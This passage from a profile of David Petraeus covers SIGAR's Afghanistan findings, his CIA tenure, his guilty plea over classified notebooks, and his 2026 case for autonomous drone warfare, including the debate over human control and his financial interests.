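The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the watchdog that Congress set up in 2008, reached a bleaker conclusion. Its *Final Report* (2025) says several former senior officials told inspectors that success on the scale the United States wanted may never have been achievable, whatever the strategy or resources. Congress had appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction by mid-2021, nearly $90 billion of it for Afghan security forces. SIGAR blamed, among other things, early alliances with corrupt and abusive strongmen, institutions the Afghans could not sustain,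 and a poor understanding of the country. The acting inspector general, Gene Aloise, said in the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’* that corruption had turned Afghans against their government and weakened the army.

SIGAR's figures support Petraeus's account of the timing. Reconstruction money peaked in the fiscal years 2009 to 2012, when Congress appropriated $58.1 billion, nearly 40 per cent of everything it provided between 2002 and 2025. But SIGAR also found that short deadlines had rewarded fast spending, which increased corruption and made programmes less effective. This casts doubt on his assumption that more money sooner would have helped. One of the quickest sources of money was the fund that let commanders pay for local projects themselves. Petraeus had used a similar fund in Mosul and told the Senate in 2011 that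 the Afghan one was "absolutely invaluable". It averaged $687 million a year from 2008 to 2012, and many of its projects exceeded the intended limit of $500,000.

Money and troops in Afghanistan could not close the insurgents' refuges in Pakistan. Petraeus placed more soldiers along the routes from the border and worked with the Pakistani army, but American agencies believed that Pakistan was also protecting the Afghan Taliban.

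His case for staying after 2020 is stronger in one respect. The United States had only 2,500 troops in Afghanistan by January 2021, and SIGAR agreed that the Afghan forces fell apart without a sustained American presence. The Afghan government had not prepared for the Americans to leave. *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds* (Myers, 2022) reported SIGAR's finding that Afghan leaders had not believed they would.

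American losses in Afghanistan were low in 2020 partly because the Taliban had agreed that February not to attack American troops in return for a full withdrawal by May 2021. If the troops had stayed, the attacks would probably have resumed. The Afghan army and police lost about 66,000 dead over two decades, and a plan that relied on them to keep fighting with such losses was less sustainable than it would seem from the number of Western troops.

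The fall of Kabul on 15 August 2021 showed that the United States had not built a state that could defend itself alone. Petraeus had accepted that test in 2011, when he told senators that the transfer to Afghan forces had to be irreversible and that there would be "one shot" at it. Whether a few thousand troops would have prevented the collapse is unknown, because no president tried that after 2021. The collapse is also weak evidence of how secure Kandahar or Marjah was in 2011, since the troops who had secured them were long gone. In its August interim report, the Afghanistan War Commission (2026), which is conducting the official inquiry, listed key documents on Obama's surge among the records it still lacked. Its final report is due in August 2027.

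### The CIA, 2011–12

The Senate confirmed Petraeus as CIA director by 94 votes to 0 on 30 June 2011. He retired from the Army on 31 August and took office on 6 September. He now oversaw analysts who had been more pessimistic than he was about Afghanistan.

Much of what the agency did under him is still secret. The best-documented drone strike of his tenure killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, on 30 September 2011. Attorney General Eric Holder confirmed in 2013 that the United States had deliberately targeted Awlaki, and a court later released a Justice Department memo that defended a CIA operation against him. For the rest, the public has to rely on outside counts and unnamed officials. The research group New America counted about 120 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, about 70 in 2011 and just under 50 in 2012, while strikes in Yemen increased. The Washington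 Post reported in 2012 that Petraeus had asked for more armed drones and for authority to strike people in Yemen whose behaviour looked suspicious, even if the CIA did not know who they were.

His proposal to arm Syrian rebels also first became public through a newspaper report, but participants later confirmed it. In the summer of 2012 he presented a plan to vet, train and equip selected groups fighting President Bashar al-Assad. Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, told the Senate in February 2013 that he had supported arming the rebels, and Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, described Petraeus's plan in her memoirs. Obama rejected the plan in 2012 but approved a covert programme the next year. That programme did not bring down Assad, but this is weak evidence that the earlier plan would have failed, because the war had changed by then and jihadist groups had grown stronger.

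On 11 September 2012 militants attacked the American diplomatic mission in Benghazi, Libya, and then a nearby CIA base, killing Ambassador Christopher Stevens and three other Americans. Republicans accused the administration of hiding the role of terrorists, and the argument came to centre on a page of talking points that the CIA had drafted for Congress. Petraeus testified about them behind closed doors in November. An Associated Press story in the Jackson Free Press gives two accounts of his testimony. A congressional staff member recalled that the CIA draft had named two militant groups, that the final text had only the word "extremist", and that Petraeus had let other agencies make changes without asking for a final review. Senator Mark Udall recalled him saying that every senior agency leader, himself included, had seen the final document. Emails that the White House released in 2013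 show that Petraeus did see a nearly final version. He wrote that he would "just as soon not use this", but left the decision to the White House staff.

### The criminal case

Petraeus resigned on 9 November 2012 over an extramarital affair with his biographer, Paula Broadwell.

The criminal case concerned eight notebooks that Petraeus kept as ISAF commander. According to the court documents, which Just Security summarises, they contained the identities of covert officers, war strategy, notes of National Security Council meetings and his conversations with Obama. Some of the material was top secret. When a Defense Department historian collected his papers, Petraeus kept the notebooks. He told Broadwell in a recorded conversation that they were "highly classified". In August 2011 he left them for several days at a house in Washington where she was staying, so that she could use them for the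 biography. He then returned them to his home in Virginia.

On 26 October 2012 two FBI agents questioned Petraeus in his CIA office. He said that he had never given Broadwell classified information or helped her get it. When he left the agency he signed a form certifying that he had no classified material, although the notebooks were still at his home, where the FBI found them in April 2013.

On 23 April 2015 he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, the unauthorised removal and retention of classified material, which then carried a maximum of one year in prison. He received two years' probation. Prosecutors and his lawyers had agreed on a $40,000 fine, but Judge David Keesler raised it to $100,000, the maximum, to make it punitive. Petraeus was not charged with lying to the FBI and the CIA, but the prosecutor said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting US Attorney Jill Westmoreland Rose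 Statement on the Sentencing* that he had also admitted doing so.

Adam Goldman reported in a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by Jewish World Review, that prosecutors threatened Petraeus in 2014 with three felony charges, including lying to the FBI and violating the Espionage Act. His lawyers replied that he had not intended to disclose secrets, that the published biography contained none, and that department guidelines advised against prosecuting a suspect who merely denies guilt. Holder, who approved the deal, later said that felony convictions would have been very hard to obtain. But *Similarities lacking in Clinton, Petraeus investigations* (Tucker, 2016) reports that James Melendres, the lead prosecutor, called the evidence of wilfulness "significant" and the false statement an aggravating feature.

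People who had leaked less went to prison, including Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who was serving 13 months for telling a Fox News reporter about an intelligence report on North Korea. In a letter to Holder quoted in WHYY's *David Petraeus is more equal than others*, Kim's lawyer called the plea deal proof of a "profound double standard". Petraeus himself had written to his staff that "oaths do matter" when the former CIA officer John Kiriakou was convicted of leaking in 2012. Prosecutors wanted to cite that message in the plea papers, but Petraeus's lawyers refused.

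The cases differ because Kim's information reached the public, while the court papers state that none of the classified material in the notebooks appeared in Broadwell's book. emptywheel's *Does Petraeus Plea Say No Classified Info Appears in "All In"?* (2015) pointed out that this statement covers only the notebooks, not anything else he may have told her. The difference helps explain why prosecutors hesitated over the Espionage Act, but it does much less to excuse the false statements Petraeus made, while running the CIA, to agents investigating the handling of secrets. In early 2016 the Pentagon decided against further punishment (Stewart and Ali, *Retired general, ex-CIA chief David Petraeus to receive no further punishment*, 2016), and he kept his rank of four-star general.

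## KKR, teaching, and his case for autonomous warfare

Petraeus joined KKR as chairman of its new KKR Global Institute in May 2013, the month after FBI agents found the notebooks in his house. Primack (2013) reported in *David Petraeus joins private equity firm KKR* that the institute would study how economic trends and government policies affected the firm's investments. Petraeus would also advise KKR's investment teams on due diligence, particularly in emerging markets. He is still chairman of the institute and a partner in the firm. He also chairs its business in the Middle East, where KKR has had offices since 2009 and has invested directly since 2019. He sits on the boards of Optiv, a cybersecurity company, and OneStream, which makes financial software.

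He also began teaching in 2013, at the City University of New York's Macaulay Honors College and the University of Southern California. The McCain Institute also lists a fellowship at Harvard and an honorary post at Exeter. He is now the Kissinger Fellow at Yale University's Jackson School of Global Affairs and senior vice-president of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security research institute in London.

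In 2023 Petraeus and Andrew Roberts published *Conflict*, a history of warfare from 1945 to the war in Ukraine; a later edition extends it to the war in Gaza. They argue that a leader's first task in war is to get the big ideas right, and that everything else follows from them. Petraeus now makes the same argument about drones.

### Early caution, 2017–19

In April 2017 Petraeus wrote *As Machines Wage War, Human Nature Endures*, an essay for the Berggruen Institute on war in the cyber age. Most of it concerns the internet and hacking. It has one sentence on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He predicted that humans would continue to set the "parameters" for what such systems did, but he did not propose a rule requiring this.

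Petraeus did ask for caution about new technology in general. He thought the careful development of nuclear doctrine in the 1950s and 1960s was an exception, and that the European powers before 1914 were more typical. They built mass industrial armies without seeing what those armies would do to each other. He concluded that security would depend more on moral imagination and "concepts of restraint" than on technological breakthroughs.

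Two years later he sounded more alarmed, warning in Axios' *Automated war* that "we might be doomed" if people allowed technology "to start making big decisions on its own".

### What he took from Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Petraeus studied a war in which both sides used drones in enormous numbers. In MacAlpine's *"Software-Defined Warfare" Has Arrived*, an interview conducted on the sidelines of a conference in Kyiv, he described a new era of war built on software and constant innovation. In April 2026 he told an interviewer that Ukraine would become the free world's most important military-industrial complex (Fortune, 2026). Its engineers updated drone software in less than a week and changed the hardware every few weeks.

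He gave his fullest figures in a September 2026 episode of RUSI's podcast *The Future of War*. He said that uncrewed systems were causing nearly 90 per cent of Russia's killed and wounded at the front, and that Ukraine was making about eight million drones a year. Massed armoured attacks had effectively stopped, he said, because surveillance and strike drones watched a deep zone on both sides of the front line.

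### The argument with Flanagan

Petraeus made his case for autonomous warfare in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay with Isaac Flanagan. Flanagan has lived in Kyiv since May 2022 and co-founded Zero Line, a non-profit that, according to Defense One's *Author Archive*, finds donors for Ukraine's pressing needs. The essay's opening, reprinted as Petraeus and Flanagan's *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, discusses jamming first. Most drones in Ukraine are remotely piloted, which means a human steers them over a communications link. When the enemy jams the link, the drone has to act alone or fail.

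*Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, likewise says that jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link to the pilot and make most of today's drones useless. But armies can counter jamming without letting drones choose their own targets. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. On other models, the pilot picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. A cable can snag, though, and each drone still needs a pilot. The case for full autonomy therefore rests as much on the shortage of pilots as on jamming.

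Petraeus and Flanagan expect autonomous drones to form swarms the size of a platoon or even a battalion that share information and coordinate without human help. They write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

This argument is most convincing for air defence, where a crew may have seconds to respond. In New Delhi in October 2026, Petraeus described software agents that could combine readings from many sensors for a commander. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Sees AI Agents Combining Sensors for Air Defense* (2026) reports that one such agent, in a hypothetical case, would choose which drone to send against an incoming one. Speed matters much less in an attack on a trench or a fuel depot, because the target stays in place.

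A commander who cannot approve each action has to tell the machines in advance what to achieve and what to avoid. Petraeus and Flanagan therefore call autonomy a "command-design problem", in a passage quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. They warn that an army which only buys the machines will have "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare". They want the armed forces first to work out concepts for using autonomous units and write them into doctrine, then to create organisations built around teams of people and machines, educate officers to command "software-defined subordinates", and train with poor communications. Hvylya also reports their complaint that NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine.

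### Five per cent for doctrine

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). In May 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan responded in The Hill with an article titled "The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake".

They supported the spending but disagreed with how it was divided. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the article, they calculated that less than 2 per cent of the $54.6 billion would go to doctrine and integration. They cited as a precedent the Predator, the remotely piloted aircraft that American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each Predator needed about 150 people to support it, and the Air Force took years to build the training system.

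They asked Congress for three things:

- to reserve at least 5 per cent of the money for doctrine, training and force design
- to build continuous feedback from users into procurement, in place of fixed contract requirements
- to require regular reports on how quickly the armed forces turn lessons from operations into doctrine, training and purchases

On the full request, the reserve would come to:

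$54.6 billion × 0.05 = $2.73 billion

Less than 2 per cent comes to under $1.1 billion, so they were asking for at least two and a half times as much. Their case for spending more on people and training is good, and the Predator is a fair example. The 5 per cent figure is harder to defend. Writing doctrine costs little, as FM 3-24 showed, and most of the reserve would go on training and reorganising units. Nobody can estimate that cost well until the new concepts exist. The third request might be more useful, because it would show Congress whether the armed forces were adapting at all.

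### The Lords lecture and the new command

Petraeus made the same case at the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, UK Defence Journal reported. He called Ukraine "the defining military laboratory of the twenty-first century" and urged Britain to become the first major Western country to reorganise its defence around its lessons. He said NATO's operational headquarters would also have to change, and that the United States had the technology but had not yet developed the "revolutionary new concept of warfare" it needed. He compared this with 2006, when the Army and Marine Corps rewrote their counterinsurgency doctrine and changed training, procurement and personnel policy to match. In a second UK Defence Journal report, he called those reforms "modest compared with what is required now" and predicted resistance from institutions, industry and legislators.

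He also cited the American war with Iran as evidence. According to The National, he said it had exposed the limits of superior military power, particularly when objectives were unclear. That point is sound, but it weakens his case a little, because a new way of fighting would not have made the objectives clearer.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The last new command of this rank was Space Command in 2019, according to the Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Weeks (2026) reported in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* that the Pentagon wants the new command running by October 2027 and needs approval from Congress.

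Petraeus praised the command but wanted faster and wider change, according to *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026). The command partly addresses his complaint by making one senior officer responsible for autonomy. But Hegseth described its task as expanding capabilities across the force, whereas Petraeus had asked for the concept to come before the equipment.

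At a conference in New Delhi on 23 October he said that armies could not take five years to redesign themselves "because we don't have five years". EconoTimes' *Petraeus Warns Militaries Cannot Wait Five Years to Adapt to Drone Warfare* (2026) also reports his forecast that autonomous systems would become more numerous in late 2026 or in 2027. CINA Radio's *We Don’t Have 5 Years* (2026), a repost of a summary by the broadcaster NDTV, describes him as warning that armies risk being left behind if they do not overhaul themselves within a year. He considers the changes needed far larger than those of 2006.

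He also said on a podcast that month that by 2030 there would be AI staff officers who "never sleep, never eat, never take a break" and the beginnings of what he called autonomous systems of autonomous systems. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) connects this prediction to a May interview in which he described sensors feeding a central command system that would direct weapons with little or no human involvement.

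### Did he change his mind?

People can control an autonomous weapon by approving each strike or by letting it act within limits they set beforehand, such as the area, the kind of target and the length of the mission.

Petraeus has been consistent about humans setting limits beforehand. In a 2017 essay he expected humans to set the parameters, and in The Hill in 2026 he and Flanagan wanted officers who could turn a commander's intent into parameters that a machine can execute. The 2017 essay did not call for human approval of each strike, so it does not contradict his later view that waiting for approval loses battles.

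The 2019 warning is harder to reconcile with that view. He has reversed himself if killing someone counts as a "big decision", but not if he meant decisions such as whether to start a war. Even then, a system that directs weapons across a battlefield would bring machines somewhat closer to making such decisions.

Petraeus's emphasis has changed. In 2017 he wanted the great powers to devote as much energy to the implications of new weapons as to the weapons themselves, but none of his three requests to Congress in 2026 would restrict what a machine may attack. He could clear up most of the doubt by saying which decisions a machine should never make and whether a person must be able to call off an attack after it has begun.

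### How much have drones changed war?

Some analysts think Petraeus exaggerates what drones can do. In 2025, he proposed that Ukraine rely on more of them, including long-range models and robotic submarines. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities replied with *David Petraeus’s Ukraine plan is a blueprint for failure* (Kavanagh, 2025).

Stephen Biddle, lead author of "Testing the Surge", made the broader case in Foreign Affairs in 2023, arguing that the losses in Ukraine were not unusual by the standards of earlier wars. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year, and armies kept using tanks. Attacks in Ukraine had failed against deep, well-manned defences and succeeded against thin ones, as they had in both world wars. His account fitted what happened in August 2024, when Ukrainian armoured columns crossed a lightly held border into Russia's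 Kursk region and took hundreds of square kilometres within weeks, although both sides had plenty of drones.

Biddle wrote before drone production reached its present scale, and newer figures support Petraeus's case. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. But casualty figures may overstate the effect of drones, because drones, unlike artillery, film their own hits, and Ukraine rewards its units for kills they can prove on video. Ukraine also turned to drones partly because it was short of shells. Jakub Jajcay, who flew attack drones there, estimated in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target, and that other weapons had already hit most of those targets.

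Even if the 90 per cent figure is right, humans still operate most of the drones in that war by remote control. The figure is therefore good evidence that drones matter, but it does little to show that autonomous drones will win.

Petraeus's 1986 warning about generalising from the latest war applies here. In Ukraine neither side controls the air, and the front has moved slowly for years. The United States would expect to fight with air superiority, and a war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea. The best test of his claim that drones have made manoeuvre obsolete would be an attack on a drone-defended line by an army with control of the air, good jammers and cheap interceptors. No such attack has taken place in Ukraine. Useful evidence about autonomy would come from exercises in which units that need human approval fight units that do not, under the same jamming.

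### Binding rules on human control

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons object to them even if they work well. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Both judgements depend on what is happening at the moment of attack. A limit that was sensible when it was set may be wrong a few hours later because a family has returned home or a soldier has surrendered. If the weapon then kills the wrong person, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

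Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the targets, area and duration of use, and require human supervisors who can step in. These rules are close to Petraeus's parameters, but the supervision requirement conflicts with his case for autonomy. He wants autonomous weapons largely because jamming will cut the link to the operator, and nobody can step in without that link.

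According to The Cipher Brief, many states also fear that removing humans from the decision would make conflict more likely and escalation harder to predict. The United States declined to support a United Nations resolution on the subject, citing its need to keep a lead over China and Russia. US policy requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous systems before use, but critics expect the speed of combat to eliminate this safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now holds Petraeus's old post at Central Command, goes further than the policy, saying that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to TechSpot.

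The best defense of Petraeus's position is that a treaty would be hard to enforce. The same drone can wait for permission or attack without it, depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which from the outside. A country that obeyed the rules might lose to one that cheated. This objection is weaker against a ban on weapons that hunt people, because a ban can discourage open production and sale even if some states cheat.

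The dispute became more urgent in October 2026 after a reported Russian drone strike killed three civilians in Ukraine and raised fears about weapons that choose their own targets. Singh wrote in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) that governments were due to decide in November on the next steps towards international rules. A public investigation of such strikes would help, as would tests comparing how often autonomous weapons and human pilots mistake civilians for soldiers. But low error rates would not persuade people who believe a machine should never decide to kill a person.

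### Financial interests

Petraeus has a financial interest in military technology, but its size is unclear. The Delphi Economic Forum's *David H. Petraeus* describes him as a venture investor in some 20 startups. Signal's *Investing Profile*, a directory of investors, lists Defense Unicorns, which supplies software to the American military, and Advanced Navigation, an Australian company. The directory is not a reliable guide to his personal investments, because it also credits him with a deal in Abu Dhabi's national oil company that looks much more like a KKR investment.

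Advanced Navigation is the most relevant company here because it makes equipment that lets vehicles, including drones, navigate without satellite signals. Petraeus chairs its international advisory board, according to RUSI, and KKR led its 2022 funding round. If armies accept his argument about jamming, they will need products of this kind. KKR has also owned defence companies outright. In 2017 it bought the Airbus electronics business that became Hensoldt, a German maker of radars and sensors, and later sold its shares.

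None of this shows that money shaped his views. Analysts at CSIS described the same weakness in remotely piloted drones, and Petraeus has asked Congress to spend a larger share of the budget on training and doctrine instead of equipment. People on the other side of the debate have interests as well. Armin Papperger, whose company Rheinmetall makes tanks and artillery, told The Atlantic in March 2026 that Ukraine's drone developers were "playing with Legos".

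A list of Petraeus's holdings, with the dates he acquired them, would show how much he stands to gain and whether he invested before or after he began arguing for autonomous warfare. Until he publishes one, editors and legislators who quote him on autonomous weapons should mention his role at Advanced Navigation.
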